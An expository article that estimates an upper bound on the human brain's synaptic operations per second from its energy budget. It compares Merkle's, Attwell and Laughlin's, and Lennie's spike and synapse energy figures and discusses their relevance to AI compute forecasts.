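# Bounding the brain's synaptic operations per second from its energy budget

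## What the calculation does and the terms it needs

Signals between nerve cells cost energy, and the brain has a limited supply of it. Dividing the supply by the cost of one signal gives the largest number of signals that the brain could produce in a second. Researchers have used this calculation since at least 1989 to limit claims about how much computation a brain performs. In one line it reads:

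events per second ≤ f × P / E

Here P is the brain's power use in watts (joules per second), f is the share of that power available to the events, and E is the energy of one event in joules. The usual figure for P is 20 watts, which *How does the brain do more with less energy?* (Wang, 2026) also gives.

Suppose that half of this, 10 watts, is available and that one event uses 10^-14 joules. Dividing the first by the second gives at most 10^15 (a million billion) events per second. Both inputs are round but realistic. *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (Merkle, 1989) used 10 watts and about half as much energy per event. The hard part is estimating the inputs and deciding what should count as an event.

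### Neurons, spikes and synapses

Neurons are cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals, and the human brain has about 86 billion of them. A neuron's dendrites branch off from its main body, the soma, and receive signals from other neurons. A long fibre, the axon, carries signals away from the soma, and its far end splits into branches that reach other cells. A branch meets another cell at a synapse, where a thin gap separates the two. Most of the estimates collected in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) give the average neuron between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses, and the whole brain between 10^14 and 10^15.

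The signal is electrical for most of its path. The neuron is enclosed by a membrane, with more sodium ions (charged atoms) outside and more potassium ions inside. As a result, the inside of a silent neuron is about 60 millivolts below the outside, a voltage called the resting potential. Ions constantly leak through the membrane, which would slowly reduce the voltage if proteins called ion pumps didn't move them back. The most important one, the sodium-potassium pump, moves three sodium ions out and two potassium ions in on each cycle. Each cycle takes energy, so a neuron uses energy even when it sends no signals.

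A spike, also called a nerve impulse or action potential, begins when incoming signals raise the voltage past a threshold. Channels in the membrane open, sodium rushes in, and the inside of the cell briefly becomes positive. This change opens the channels in the next stretch of membrane, so the pulse travels down the axon and into its branches.

The signal becomes chemical at the synapse. The spike lets calcium into the end of the axon, and the calcium can cause a vesicle, a tiny sac of transmitter molecules, to fuse with the membrane and empty into the gap. The transmitter binds to receptors on the receiving neuron, opening channels that push its voltage up or down. Often a spike releases no transmitter. The average chance that a spike causes release ranges from less than one in ten at some synapses to more than nine in ten at others.

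Because release often fails, synaptic arrivals and releases have to be counted separately. A synaptic arrival is one spike reaching one synapse, whether or not any transmitter comes out. Carlsmith calls this a "spike through synapse". A release is the discharge of one vesicle of transmitter. "Synaptic event" can mean either. *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003), which calculates the energy use of the human cortex (the brain's folded outer layer), assumes 17,500 synapses per neuron, more than most estimates, and a failure rate of 50 percent. On those figures, a single spike causes 17,500 arrivals and, on average, 8,750 releases. A ceiling of 10^15 per second therefore means different things for arrivals and releases, and is ambiguous if it is given in synaptic events.

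### Where a spike uses energy

*How Much Energy Does It Take to Think?* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) reports that the brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's weight and uses about 20 percent of its energy. The blood delivers this energy as glucose, a sugar, which cells use to make adenosine triphosphate (ATP), the molecule that powers their ion pumps and other processes. Ashrafi and Ryan's review of the energy supply of nerve terminals describes the two stages: glycolysis, which splits the glucose, and oxidative phosphorylation, which uses oxygen and yields most of the ATP. Lennie uses a yield of 30 ATP molecules per glucose molecule.

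If a mole of ATP (6 × 10^23 molecules) provides 50 kilojoules, one molecule provides about 8.3 × 10^-20 joules. For scale, *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) estimates that an average synapse in the primate cortex consumes 160,000 to 280,000 ATP molecules per second, or roughly 2 × 10^-14 watts.

Lennie's figures show where the ATP goes when a human cortical neuron fires one spike. The soma, where the neuron's inputs come together, uses only 0.25 percent. The spike also spreads into the dendrites, which use 6 percent. The axon uses 33 percent because the spike has to change the voltage along its whole length. An average neuron in Lennie's calculation has about 100 millimetres of axon within the cortex, counting all its branches. At the synapses, releasing transmitter takes 5 percent, and recovering and recycling it takes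 another 4 percent. The largest share, 52 percent, is used by the receiving neurons, which have to pump out the ions that came in when their receptors opened.

Most of this ATP goes to pumps that act after the signal has passed. Ions flow through an open channel without using ATP because their concentrations differ on the two sides, and each signal reduces that difference a little. *Dysregulation of Astrocyte Ion Homeostasis and Its Relevance for Stroke-Induced Brain Damage*, a review, attributes the majority of the brain's activity-related ATP use to restoring it. Estimating the energy used by a spike or a synaptic event therefore largely means working out how many ions crossed the membrane. The sodium-potassium pump uses one ATP for every three sodium ions it removes, so the ion count converts directly into ATP and then into joules.

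### Ceilings and best estimates

The inequality follows from the conservation of energy. If N events happen each second and each uses E joules, together they use N × E watts, which cannot exceed the f × P watts available to them. The result is a true ceiling only if the figure for available power is not too low and the figure for energy per event is not too high. When these values are uncertain, a ceiling therefore needs a high estimate of the power and a low estimate of the energy per event. A best estimate of the actual rate needs middle values for every term, since leaning in either direction would bias it.

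The 20 watts usually quoted for the brain is the energy in the glucose that reaches it, as Levy and Calvert (2020) point out in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*. Cells lose part of that energy as heat when they make ATP, so a calculation that treats all 20 watts as ATP overstates the supply. This doesn't invalidate a ceiling, but it would make a best estimate too high.

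Overestimating the energy used by one part of signalling can seriously distort the calculation. In *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, Attwell and Laughlin (2001) estimated the energy used for signalling in rodents, which Lennie later scaled up to human neurons. For a spike, they calculated the least sodium that could produce the change in voltage, then multiplied it by four because sodium flowing in and potassium flowing out partly cancel each other while both sets of channels are open. The factor of four came from the squid giant axon. In *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012) replaced it with 1.24, based on measurements of mammalian cortical neurons, where the two flows overlap much less. The share of the cortex's signalling energy attributed to spikes fell from 47 percent to 21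 percent.

With the lower factor in Lennie's breakdown, the total energy used by a spike, including its synapses, drops by about 27 percent. A limit based on the old figure would therefore be about a quarter too low, and a brain could exceed it without using more energy than it has. The error is small for a calculation that works in powers of ten, but a limit that is too low isn't a valid upper bound. There may also be an error in the other direction. A more recent review, *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, suggests that budgets of this kind have underestimated the energy used to recycle vesicles. If so, the brain has enough energy for fewer events than the calculation allows, and the limit still holds but is looser than necessary.

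Merkle assumed small gaps in the axon's insulation, which take less energy to recharge, so his energy per operation errs on the safe side for an upper bound. His power figure is less obviously safe. He rounded 25 watts down to 10, reasoning that much of the brain's energy does no useful computation, and this is valid only if at least 15 watts go to other uses. Lennie's best estimate for the average cortical neuron was 0.16 spikes per second, and he got 0.94 with inputs that all tend to understate the energy needed. AI Impacts' *Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing* (2015) uses his analysis to put the rate at about 0.16, and probably not much more than one.

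Every generous assumption raises the ceiling and makes it less informative. If each event took 10^-20 joules, less than a single ATP molecule provides, 10 watts would support 10^21 events per second. Nobody would dispute that limit, but it would rule out almost none of the claims people have made about the brain.

E must also be an average over the events the brain actually produces. Spikes on long axons use more energy than spikes on short ones, so if E came only from neurons with long axons, the brain could produce more events than the formula allows.

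### Averages and bursts

Since P is the power of the whole brain, the ceiling applies to the total over all neurons, and any one neuron can fire much faster than the average. Lennie notes that cortical neurons in monkeys performing a task can briefly reach 100 spikes per second, and gives ten spikes in 200 milliseconds as an example of a strong signal. That is 50 spikes per second, about 312 times the average of 0.16. The energy budget therefore allows such a signal in one cortical neuron in 312 at any moment, if all the others are silent. Many of the others fire a little, so the number allowed is smaller.

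Mental effort raises the limit only slightly. According to *The restless brain*, changes in brain activity often add less than 5 percent to the brain's resting energy use. Extra firing in one region must therefore draw mostly on energy that other regions do not use.

The limit is also an average over time. A neuron can fire a rapid burst using ion concentration differences that its pumps built up earlier, and the pumps then use ATP to restore them. For a few hundred milliseconds, the neuron can fire faster than its energy supply can sustain, but over longer periods the rate has to fall to what the supply can support. A recording of a neuron firing at 100 spikes per second therefore doesn't contradict an average limit of one per second.

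### Why anyone wants the number

The more obvious way to estimate synaptic arrivals per second is to multiply the number of synapses by an average firing rate, but neither number is firm. With 10^14 synapses and a rate of 0.1 hertz (one spike every ten seconds), the answer is 10^13 arrivals per second, while with 10^15 synapses and 100 hertz, a rate some older estimates assumed, it is 10^17. Carlsmith found published estimates of this type between about 10^12 and 10^17, in a mixture of units, and traced the spread mainly to these two inputs. Across all methods, AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists answers from 10^12 to 10^28. An energy ceiling limits the product of synapse count and firing rate, so it can exclude a combination of the two even when each looks reasonable alone.

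That last range is in FLOP/s, the unit most people in this debate want. Computers store many numbers in floating-point form, as a string of digits multiplied by a power of a fixed base, much like scientific notation. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. The V100, a computer chip that cost around $10,000 in 2020, performs about 10^14 FLOP/s. If each synaptic arrival were equivalent to one FLOP, which is a disputed assumption, 10^13 arrivals per second would correspond to a tenth of a V100 and 10^17 to a thousand V100s.

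AI forecasters have used figures like these for decades. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil used them to estimate when affordable computers would match the brain. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, Bio Anchors, drew on Carlsmith's analysis and used the brain as one guide to how much computation it would take to train a human-level AI. Cotra's central date fell in the 2050s, which now looks much too late. Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, attributes most of the error to Cotra's assumption that algorithms would improve by about 30 percent a year, when they actually improved by about 200 percent.

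The brain figure caused comparatively little error there, probably because effective computation grew so quickly. This measure, which counts both more hardware and better algorithms, grew about 10.7-fold a year according to the retrospective, against an expected 3.6-fold. At the faster rate, a thousandfold mistake in the computation required moves the date by only about three years, compared with a little over five at the slower rate.

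The number matters more when someone compares a brain and a machine directly. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), an August post from Planned Obsolescence, compares about 10^15 FLOP/s for a ten-year-old's brain with perhaps 4 × 10^11 FLOP for each token (roughly, a piece of a word) that a leading AI model processes, and concludes that the AI is considerably more efficient than the child at learning a video game. That conclusion could change if the brain figure were off by a factor of a hundred. An energy ceiling limits the number of synaptic arrivals per second, so it can test the brain figure only after someone has settled how many FLOPs each arrival counts as.

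## Choosing the event and pricing it in joules

The calculation can count any of four events: a spike crossing one millimetre of axon, a whole spike, a spike arriving at a synapse, or a release of transmitter. Each gives a valid upper bound as long as the energy figure and the final count refer to the same event. Comparisons between brains and computers usually need a count of arrivals, since one neuron might affect another at each arrival. Physical experiments measure other quantities, such as the current through a patch of membrane or the amount of transmitter in a vesicle, so much of the work is converting these measurements into joules per event.

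### Converting between events

By Lennie's figures for the human cortex, a spike travels along 100 millimetres of axon, which carries 175 synapses per millimetre, or one about every 6 micrometres. Each spike therefore arrives at 17,500 synapses and triggers 8,750 transmitter releases.

Mixing up the units can cause a small error or an enormous one. Dividing by the energy of an arrival to get a ceiling on releases makes the ceiling twice too high, or four times too high if only a quarter of arrivals cause a release. Treating a millimetre of axon as holding one synapse undercounts arrivals 175-fold. Dividing the brain's power by the energy of a whole spike and calling the result synaptic operations per second gives a number 17,500 times too low.

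Synapses can also be confused with connections between pairs of neurons, because one neuron usually contacts another at several points. *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* (2026) reports that a connection between two excitatory neurons in the human temporal cortex has about four synapses on average. It also gives at least 30,000 synapses for a pyramidal neuron (the main excitatory type) in the upper layers of the human cortex, which works out to about 7,500 connections. The ceiling on messages from one neuron to another would then be about a quarter of the ceiling on arrivals at synapses.

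A whole spike is an awkward unit because its energy varies so much between cells. Howarth and colleagues estimate that a granule cell, a tiny neuron in the rat's cerebellum, uses 1.32 × 10^8 ATP molecules per second on signalling. About 10 percent of that goes on spikes, and the cell fires about three times a second, so each spike takes roughly 4.4 million ATP. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* reports 119 million ATP per spike for a neuron in the rat's cortex, based on the same budget. Neither figure includes the energy used at synapses. The energy per spike arriving at a synapse should vary less, at least within the cortex, because a neuron with more synapses generally needs more axon to reach them.

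### Merkle's millimetre of axon

Merkle used distance as his basic unit. He noted that as gates got faster and smaller, sending signals between them was becoming a major limit on computers. A brain also needs spikes to carry information between synapses in order to compute, so he set out to bound the total distance its spikes could travel in a second.

Merkle considered axons wrapped in myelin, a fatty insulating sheath. The sheath has gaps about a millimetre apart, called nodes of Ranvier, and a spike jumps from one node to the next. He treated each node and the insulated stretch after it as a capacitor, a device that stores charge on either side of a thin barrier. A spike discharges the capacitor, and the cell then has to recharge it.

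Capacitance, measured in farads, is the charge stored per volt. Nerve membrane has about one microfarad per square centimetre, which gives 3 × 10^-13 farads for a small node of 30 square micrometres. The insulated stretch is 500 times as long as the node, but the sheath reduces its capacitance per unit of area about 250-fold, so it adds twice the node's capacitance, for a total of 9 × 10^-13 farads.

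For the voltage, Merkle added the 60 millivolts of the resting potential to about 50 millivolts for the difference in sodium concentration, which also pushes sodium into the cell. That makes 110 millivolts, or 0.11 volts. The energy in a capacitor is half the capacitance times the square of the voltage:

½ × (9 × 10^-13) × 0.11² ≈ 5 × 10^-15 joules

This is the energy for one spike to cross one millimetre. With 10 watts, the brain's spikes could together travel at most 2 × 10^15 millimetres (two billion kilometres) per second.

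To turn millimetres into synaptic operations, Merkle needed the average distance between synapses, which neuroscience textbooks did not usually give. He inferred it from how fast people see. A person can recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds, and each synapse delays the signal by about a millisecond, so the signal can pass through at most 100 synapses. It probably travels about 100 millimetres, from the eye to the back of the brain and a little further. A hundred synapses in 100 millimetres is one per millimetre, so Merkle's ceiling became 2 × 10^15 synaptic operations per second.

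That inference gives the distance between successive synapses on a signal's route through the brain. But a spike also travels down every branch of its axon and reaches thousands of synapses at nearly the same time, most of which are not on the route from the eye to recognition. Synapses along an axon are therefore much closer together than Merkle's argument suggests.

Merkle compared the result with two estimates that did not use energy. The first multiplied 10^15 synapses by 10 impulses per second to get 10^16 operations per second. The second started from the retina, which sends its output through about a million axons. He assumed that producing the signal in each axon took 10,000 additions per second, or 10^10 for the whole retina. He also assumed that the brain had 100 to 10,000 times as many nerve cells as the retina, which gave 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second. From all three methods,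 he concluded that the brain's raw power was between 10^13 and 10^16 operations per second.

Merkle thought his energy bound was unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of ten. He expected any error to make the bound too high, since thicker axons and axons without myelin both use more energy than the axon he chose.

### Counting ions in a rat neuron

In *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, Attwell and Laughlin counted the ions that pumps have to move back across the membrane, first for the spike and then for the neurotransmitter releases it causes.

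A neuron in the rat's cortex has about 4 centimetres of unmyelinated axon, 0.3 micrometres in diameter. With a membrane capacitance of one microfarad per square centimetre, raising the axon's voltage by 100 millivolts during a spike takes 3.77 × 10^-11 coulombs of charge. Each sodium ion carries 1.6 × 10^-19 coulombs, so at least 236 million ions have to enter. The soma needs another 12 million and the dendrites 39 million, for a minimum of 288 million. The factor of four for overlapping currents raises this to 1.15 billion. Pumping them out at three ions per ATP takes 384 million ATP.

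The estimate for the releases is based on the energy used by a single vesicle, which contains about 4,000 molecules of glutamate, the brain's main excitatory transmitter. Glutamate opens two kinds of channel in the receiving neuron. About 200,000 sodium ions enter through the fast kind, and the pumps use 67,000 ATP molecules to remove them. The slower kind, the NMDA receptors, lets in sodium and some calcium, and removing those ions takes 70,000 ATP. Other receptors add about 3,000. The sending neuron uses 12,000 ATP to remove the calcium that triggered the release. Collecting, processing and repackaging the glutamate takes another 11,000, and fusing the vesicle with the membrane and re-forming it takes less than 1,000.

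A release takes 164,000 ATP in total, the figure listed in BioNumbers, a Harvard database of biological quantities. Almost all of that energy is used to move ions. About 100 ions enter the receiving neuron for every molecule of glutamate, so the synapse acts as an amplifier, and the amplified current uses most of the energy.

A spike in a rat neuron reaches about 8,000 synapses. Attwell and Laughlin assumed that a quarter of them release a vesicle, so each spike causes 2,000 releases, which use 328 million ATP. The spike itself uses another 384 million, for a total of about 710 million. That is 89,000 ATP per spike arrival at a synapse, or 356,000 per vesicle release.

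The largest item in the energy of a release, the sodium that enters through the fast channels, is also one of the least certain. Measurements from well-studied synapses outside the cortex gave a little under 100,000 ions per release. For pyramidal neurons of the cortex, estimates ranged from 140,000 to almost 1.9 million, though the highest was probably more than four times too large. Attwell and Laughlin chose 200,000, giving more weight to the measurements from outside the cortex because they were better. If the true number were 400,000, a release would use about 40 percent more energy and the ceiling would be lower.

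One test of the whole budget is to predict how much energy the rat's cortex uses. With neurons firing four times a second, the predicted energy use for signalling was 30 micromoles of ATP per gram of tissue per minute. The measured total is between 33 and 50, which leaves a plausible amount for everything else a cell does. This is good evidence that the budget has no very large error. It can't confirm the individual items, because the firing rate and the energy used outside signalling were both uncertain enough that a mistake in any one item could go undetected, as the incorrect factor of four did.

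### Scaling the spike up to a human neuron

Lennie assumed that single synapses work the same way in humans and rats, but that human neurons have more synapses and longer fibres. A cubic millimetre of human cortex contains about 700 million synapses and 40,000 neurons, or 17,500 synapses per neuron. A human neuron's axon and dendrites are about 2.5 times as long as a rat's and equally thick, so a spike needs 2.5 times as much energy to travel through them.

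Lennie estimated that a spike uses 2.4 billion ATP, 3.3 times the figure for the rat. The currents that the spike's 8,750 transmitter releases cause in the receiving neurons take about 1.2 billion, sending the spike along the axon takes 920 million, and releasing and recycling the transmitter takes 210 million. The receiving neurons use more than the axon, whereas in the rat budget the axon used slightly more. At 8.3 × 10^-20 joules per ATP, a spike uses 2.0 × 10^-10 joules.

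Dividing by 17,500 gives the energy of an average arrival, about 1.4 × 10^5 ATP or 1.1 × 10^-14 joules. A release uses twice as much, about 2.7 × 10^5 ATP or 2.3 × 10^-14 joules.

The figure for a release is higher than the 164,000 ATP in the rat budget because it includes the energy needed to bring the spike to the synapse, and also the energy of the arrival that failed. The energy of an arrival likewise depends on how often arrivals succeed. If p is the probability of release, Lennie's numbers give approximately:

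ATP per arrival = 53,000 + 164,000 × p

The 53,000 is each synapse's share of the energy that carries the spike through the neuron. Dividing the whole expression by p gives the ATP per release.

Lennie called the 50 percent failure rate conservative. When neurons fire rarely and the tissue is near body temperature, fewer than 20 percent of arrivals in the cortex fail to trigger a release. With p at 0.8, an arrival uses about 1.5 × 10^-14 joules, which lowers the ceiling on arrivals by about a quarter, but the ceiling on releases rises by about a sixth because fewer arrivals fail. A ceiling on "synaptic events" therefore can't be corrected for a new failure rate unless it specifies whether the events are arrivals or releases.

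Tripling the number of synapses per neuron reduces the energy per arrival by only about a third. The number affects only the 53,000, since each release uses the same energy however many synapses there are. On the same length of axon, an arrival would use about 1.4 × 10^-14 joules with 10,000 synapses and about 9 × 10^-15 joules with the 30,000 reported for the upper layers of the human cortex.

For the same reason, an arrival takes almost the same energy in rats and humans. The rat has about 5 micrometres of axon for each synapse and the human about 6. If half the arrivals succeed in both species, an arrival uses 130,000 ATP in the rat and 135,000 in the human, even though a whole spike uses far more in the human. Using an arrival as the unit therefore removes most of the uncertainty about human anatomy. The similarity doesn't independently confirm the human number, because Lennie took the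 energy of a synapse from the rat.

*Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* divides the total energy use of primate cortex by its number of synapses, and estimates that each synapse uses 160,000 to 280,000 ATP per second. That is enough for one or two arrivals per second, if the cortex used energy for nothing else.

The conversion from ATP to joules is uncertain too. A molecule of ATP yields more energy when a cell keeps its ATP concentration high relative to the products of breaking it down. *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* uses a value measured in brain tissue, 9.78 × 10^-20 joules, which is 18 percent above the usual one. This value would raise the energy of an arrival to 1.3 × 10^-14 joules. That would lower the ceiling unless the brain's power was also calculated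 from a number of ATP molecules per second, in which case the conversion factor cancels when the power is divided by the energy of an arrival.

### Why Merkle's figure is so close to Lennie's

Merkle's estimate of 5 × 10^-15 joules per synaptic operation is a little under half of the 1.1 × 10^-14 that follows from Lennie. The two estimates were made 14 years apart by unrelated methods, and they are close because two large errors almost cancel.

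Lennie's figure for the axon is 6.6 × 10^-13 joules per millimetre, about 130 times Merkle's. Roughly a factor of ten arises because a millimetre of thin axon without myelin has about ten times the capacitance of the insulated axon Merkle assumed. The allowance for overlapping currents adds a factor of four. The remaining factor of three arises because Merkle counted only the energy stored in the charged membrane, and the pumps use about three times that to remove the sodium.

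Myelin seems to save less energy than Merkle's calculation implies. Michael Häusser and Arnd Roth ran a simulation for Lennie in which a spike in a human neuron with 100 millimetres of myelinated axon needed 76 percent as much sodium as a spike in one with a bare axon. The energy per millimetre is then about 100 times Merkle's figure. Lennie cautioned that little was known about the properties of myelinated axons within the cortex, so this is weaker evidence than the figure for bare axons.

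Merkle's other error was to assume one synapse per millimetre of axon, when Lennie's anatomical figures give 175. Spreading 6.6 × 10^-13 joules over 175 synapses gives 3.8 × 10^-15 joules of axon energy per arrival, slightly less than the 5 × 10^-15 Merkle used. His figure is lower than the full energy of an arrival mainly because he left out the synapse, which uses more than half the energy.

The two errors in Merkle's estimate offset each other by chance, so correcting only one gives a much worse answer. Using his energy per millimetre with the real density of synapses raises the ceiling at 10 watts from 2 × 10^15 to 3.5 × 10^17 arrivals per second, which is too high to exclude much. Using Lennie's energy with Merkle's spacing lowers it to 1.5 × 10^13, which is far too low to be an upper bound.

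### Cheaper spikes

The most important correction since 2003 overturned the factor of four for overlapping currents. Häusser, who was not involved in that work, compared the overlap to "hitting the gas and the brake at the same time" in The Scientist's *Neurons don't waste energy*. Henrik Alle doubted that neurons wasted so much energy. He and his colleagues recorded spikes in mossy fibres, a type of axon in the rat's hippocampus, and measured the currents that produce them.

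*Energy-efficient action potentials in hippocampal mossy fibers* (2009) reports that the sodium current stops quickly and the potassium current starts late, so the two hardly overlap. The sodium entering during a spike was only 1.3 times the theoretical minimum. A later review, Faria-Pereira and Morais (2022), in *Synapses*, attributes this efficiency to myelinated axons in vertebrates. But mossy fibres have no myelin, so the result also applies to the kind of axon in Lennie's calculation.

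Using the value of 1.24 for cortical neurons, Howarth and colleagues cut the energy of the spike itself by 69 percent. They left the energy of the synapses unchanged, so their estimate for all signalling in the rat's cortex fell by less, from 30 to 20.4 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute. Applying the same 69 percent cut to the human neuron lowers the energy of an arrival to about 8.3 × 10^-15 joules.

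| Event | Number per spike | ATP per event (Lennie) | Joules per event (Lennie) | Joules with the lower overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole spike, with its synapses | 1 | 2.4 × 10^9 | 2.0 × 10^-10 | 1.5 × 10^-10 |
| One millimetre of axon, without synapses | 100 | 7.9 × 10^6 | 6.6 × 10^-13 | 2.0 × 10^-13 |
| Synaptic arrival | 17,500 | 1.4 × 10^5 | 1.1 × 10^-14 | 8.3 × 10^-15 |
| Release | 8,750 | 2.7 × 10^5 | 2.3 × 10^-14 | 1.7 × 10^-14 |

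For a given amount of power, this raises the ceilings on arrivals and releases by about 37 percent. The exact overlap matters little because the axon is now a minor part of the total. Howarth and colleagues used factors from 1.04 to 2 for different cells in the cerebellum. Even with a factor of 2 in the cortex, an arrival would use only about 9 × 10^-15 joules.

The best estimate of the energy per arrival is therefore about 8 × 10^-15 joules, but a ceiling needs a figure that is unlikely to be too high. Combining the lower spike energy with the rat budget's assumption that only a quarter of arrivals succeed gives 4.8 × 10^-15 joules, almost exactly Merkle's number. His figure is therefore a sensible low value for the energy of an arrival, although he reached it for the wrong reasons and it leaves little margin.

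### Costs that the budgets may have missed

Other revisions would raise the energy per event and lower the ceiling. Ju, Hines and Yu (2016), in *Cable energy function of cortical axons*, questioned estimating a spike's energy by counting sodium ions. They derived the energy along the length of an axon from the standard equations for its currents. In their model, counting sodium underestimated the energy by 20 to 70 percent.

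If the true energy of a spike's travel is 70 percent higher than the count suggests, the energy per arrival rises by less than 10 percent. If the count misses 70 percent of the true energy, the true figure is more than three times as large, which would cancel the whole saving from the lower overlap. The result comes from a model, and models have been misleading on this question before. Simulations by Roth and Häusser had appeared to support the factor of four in the original rat budget, giving 330 million ATP for one type of neuron and 540 million for another, against Attwell and Laughlin's 384 million. Measured currents then showed that the factor was about three times too large. The calculation by Ju and colleagues therefore justifies allowing some margin, but not returning to the old figure.

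Learning also takes energy, because changing a synapse's strength requires modifying its proteins and moving receptors. Karbowski (2021), in *Energetics of stochastic BCM type synaptic plasticity and storing of accurate information*, says this uses on average 4 to 11 percent as much energy as fast excitatory transmission, based on his earlier analysis of the molecules involved. Including it would lower the ceiling by a few percent at most.

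Inhibitory synapses, which make the receiving neuron less likely to fire, have usually seemed to use little energy. They mostly let in chloride ions, which move down a smaller electrochemical gradient than sodium does. In *Direct energy consumption by inhibitory GABAA receptors*, Menzikov, Zaichenko and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that some of the receptors at these synapses break down ATP themselves, and they give arguments for and against the idea.

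A separate energy estimate for inhibitory synapses would probably change the figures here very little, even if it proved correct. Attwell and Laughlin treated every synapse as excitatory, because about 90 percent are, and Lennie used their numbers. The budgets therefore assign each inhibitory synapse the same energy as an excitatory one. The average would rise only if an inhibitory synapse used more than that. If inhibitory currents used no energy, the rat budget would be only 3 percent too high.

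The energy needed to recycle vesicles is less certain. Attwell and Laughlin knew that the mechanics were poorly understood and allowed only about 800 ATP for fusing a vesicle with the membrane and recovering it. Faria-Pereira and Morais write that researchers now assume recovery is one of the most energy-demanding processes in an active nerve terminal, but nobody has yet established its share of the terminal's energy use.

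Recovery would matter here only if it took far more energy than Attwell and Laughlin allowed. If it took ten times as much, an arrival would use about 3 percent more energy than in Lennie's calculation. If it took a hundred times as much, an arrival would use about 29 percent more, roughly enough to offset the saving from spikes that use less energy.

Vesicles also use energy before they are released. Pumps push protons into each vesicle, and the resulting gradient drives transmitter in. Some of the protons leak out, so the pumps must keep running even when no spike arrives. Attwell and Laughlin estimated that if a vesicle was stored for 100 seconds before release, the leak would add about 3 percent to the energy of that release. They left it out of their total.

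More recent work suggests that this was too low. *Synaptic vesicle pools are a major hidden resting metabolic burden* identifies the vesicles as a major reason nerve terminals use so much energy at rest. Faria-Pereira and Morais report an estimate from rat hippocampal neurons that keeping the vesicles acidic takes about 44 percent of a resting terminal's energy. A 2026 review, *Cognitive demand as a neurometabolic stress test in diabetes-associated cognitive impairment*, likewise describes countering the proton leak as a substantial use of energy.

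This energy shouldn't be included in the figure for an arrival or a release, because the neuron uses it whether or not anything happens at the synapse. It lowers the ceiling by reducing f, the share of the brain's power available for events. Adding it to the energy of each event as well would count it twice and make the ceiling too low.

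## Finding how much of the brain's power the events can use

The energy of a spike or a synaptic event is measured in ATP, so the power available for it must be measured in ATP too. Only about half of the 20 watts the brain takes in as glucose ends up in ATP. Some of the ATP powers regions outside the cortex, and much of the rest maintains cells whether or not they send signals.

### From glucose to ATP

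Lennie cites a median estimate of 77 milligrams of glucose per minute for a young adult's brain, which is 7.1 × 10^-6 moles per second. Burning a mole of glucose completely yields about 2.8 million joules, so the brain takes in

7.1 × 10^-6 × 2.8 × 10^6 ≈ 20 watts

With 30 ATP per glucose and 50,000 joules per mole of ATP, the same glucose provides

7.1 × 10^-6 × 30 × 50,000 ≈ 10.7 watts

The other 9.3 watts are lost as heat. At 8.3 × 10^-15 joules per arrival, 20 watts would power 2.4 × 10^15 arrivals per second, and 10.7 watts would power 1.3 × 10^15. Dividing the full 20 watts by the ATP energy each arrival uses therefore makes the ceiling almost twice as high as it needs to be.

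Counted in molecules, the supply is about 1.3 × 10^20 ATP per second, which can be divided directly by the ATP per event.

The yield of 30 ATP per glucose molecule is an assumption. Older textbooks gave 38, which would raise the supply to 13.5 watts. Cells that break glucose down only partway get much less. Neural tissue can also make ATP from some amino acids, according to Quanta Magazine, though the vast majority comes from glucose. A cautious ceiling could therefore be a few watts above 10.7, but these uncertainties don't justify going back to 20.

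The conversion also makes it easier to defend Merkle's rounding of 25 watts down to 10. If the 25 watts were glucose, they would yield about 13.4 watts of ATP and lose the other 11.6 as heat, which is most of the 15 watts he removed. Only the remaining 3.4 watts would have to go to something other than signals, and the upkeep of the brain's cells easily uses that much.

### Whole brain or cortex

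Lennie's figures for the energy of a spike come from the cortex, which has its own energy budget. Lennie multiplied a cortical mass of 475 grams by a glucose consumption of 0.40 micromoles per gram per minute and got 34 milligrams of glucose per minute, or 44 percent of the brain's total. That corresponds to 3.4 × 10^21 ATP molecules per minute, or about 4.7 watts.

The glucose measurements mostly agree, though they tend to come from sensory areas. The highest value Lennie found in the literature, 0.60 micromoles, would give the cortex about 7 watts. The volume is less certain. One study of a single brain found about twice the volume Lennie used, and a larger cortex would use more total energy at the same rate per gram.

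Dividing 4.7 watts by the energy of a cortical event gives a ceiling on events per second in the cortex alone. Using 10.7 watts instead gives a ceiling for the whole brain, but assumes that an event elsewhere uses at least as much energy as one in the cortex.

The share of energy that goes to spikes and synapses varies so much between brain regions that an estimate for one can be badly wrong for another. In the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, most cells are granule cells, whose long axons use a lot of energy to maintain their resting potentials. Howarth and colleagues estimate that resting potentials use 34 percent of the energy in the rat's cerebellar cortex and housekeeping another 38 percent. That leaves 28 percent for spikes and synapses, less than half the share in their budget for the rat's cerebral cortex.

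### What else uses the ATP

Lennie used subtraction to estimate how much of the cortex's ATP goes to signals. The first step uses ouabain, a drug that stops the sodium-potassium pump. Ouabain reduces the brain's energy use by about half, so the pump normally uses about half of the ATP.

The pump also maintains the resting potentials of neurons and glia, the brain's supporting cells. Lennie estimated the energy this takes by scaling up figures for the rat in proportion to the neuron's membrane area. A human neuron needs 8.6 × 10^8 ATP per second, and an astrocyte, the main type of glial cell in these budgets, needs 3.1 × 10^8. For all the cells of the cortex, this comes to 1.3 × 10^21 of the 1.7 × 10^21 ATP that the pump uses per minute. The remainder, about 3.9 × 10^20, is available to pump back the ions that spikes and synaptic inputs move.

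| Use of ATP in the human cortex | Share (Lennie) | Watts, out of 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Resting potentials of neurons | 28% | 1.3 |
| Resting potentials of glia | 10% | 0.5 |
| Pumping ions back after spikes and synaptic inputs | 13% | 0.6 |
| Calcium movements and transmitter recycling | under 2% | under 0.1 |
| Functions unrelated to signalling | about 48% | about 2.3 |

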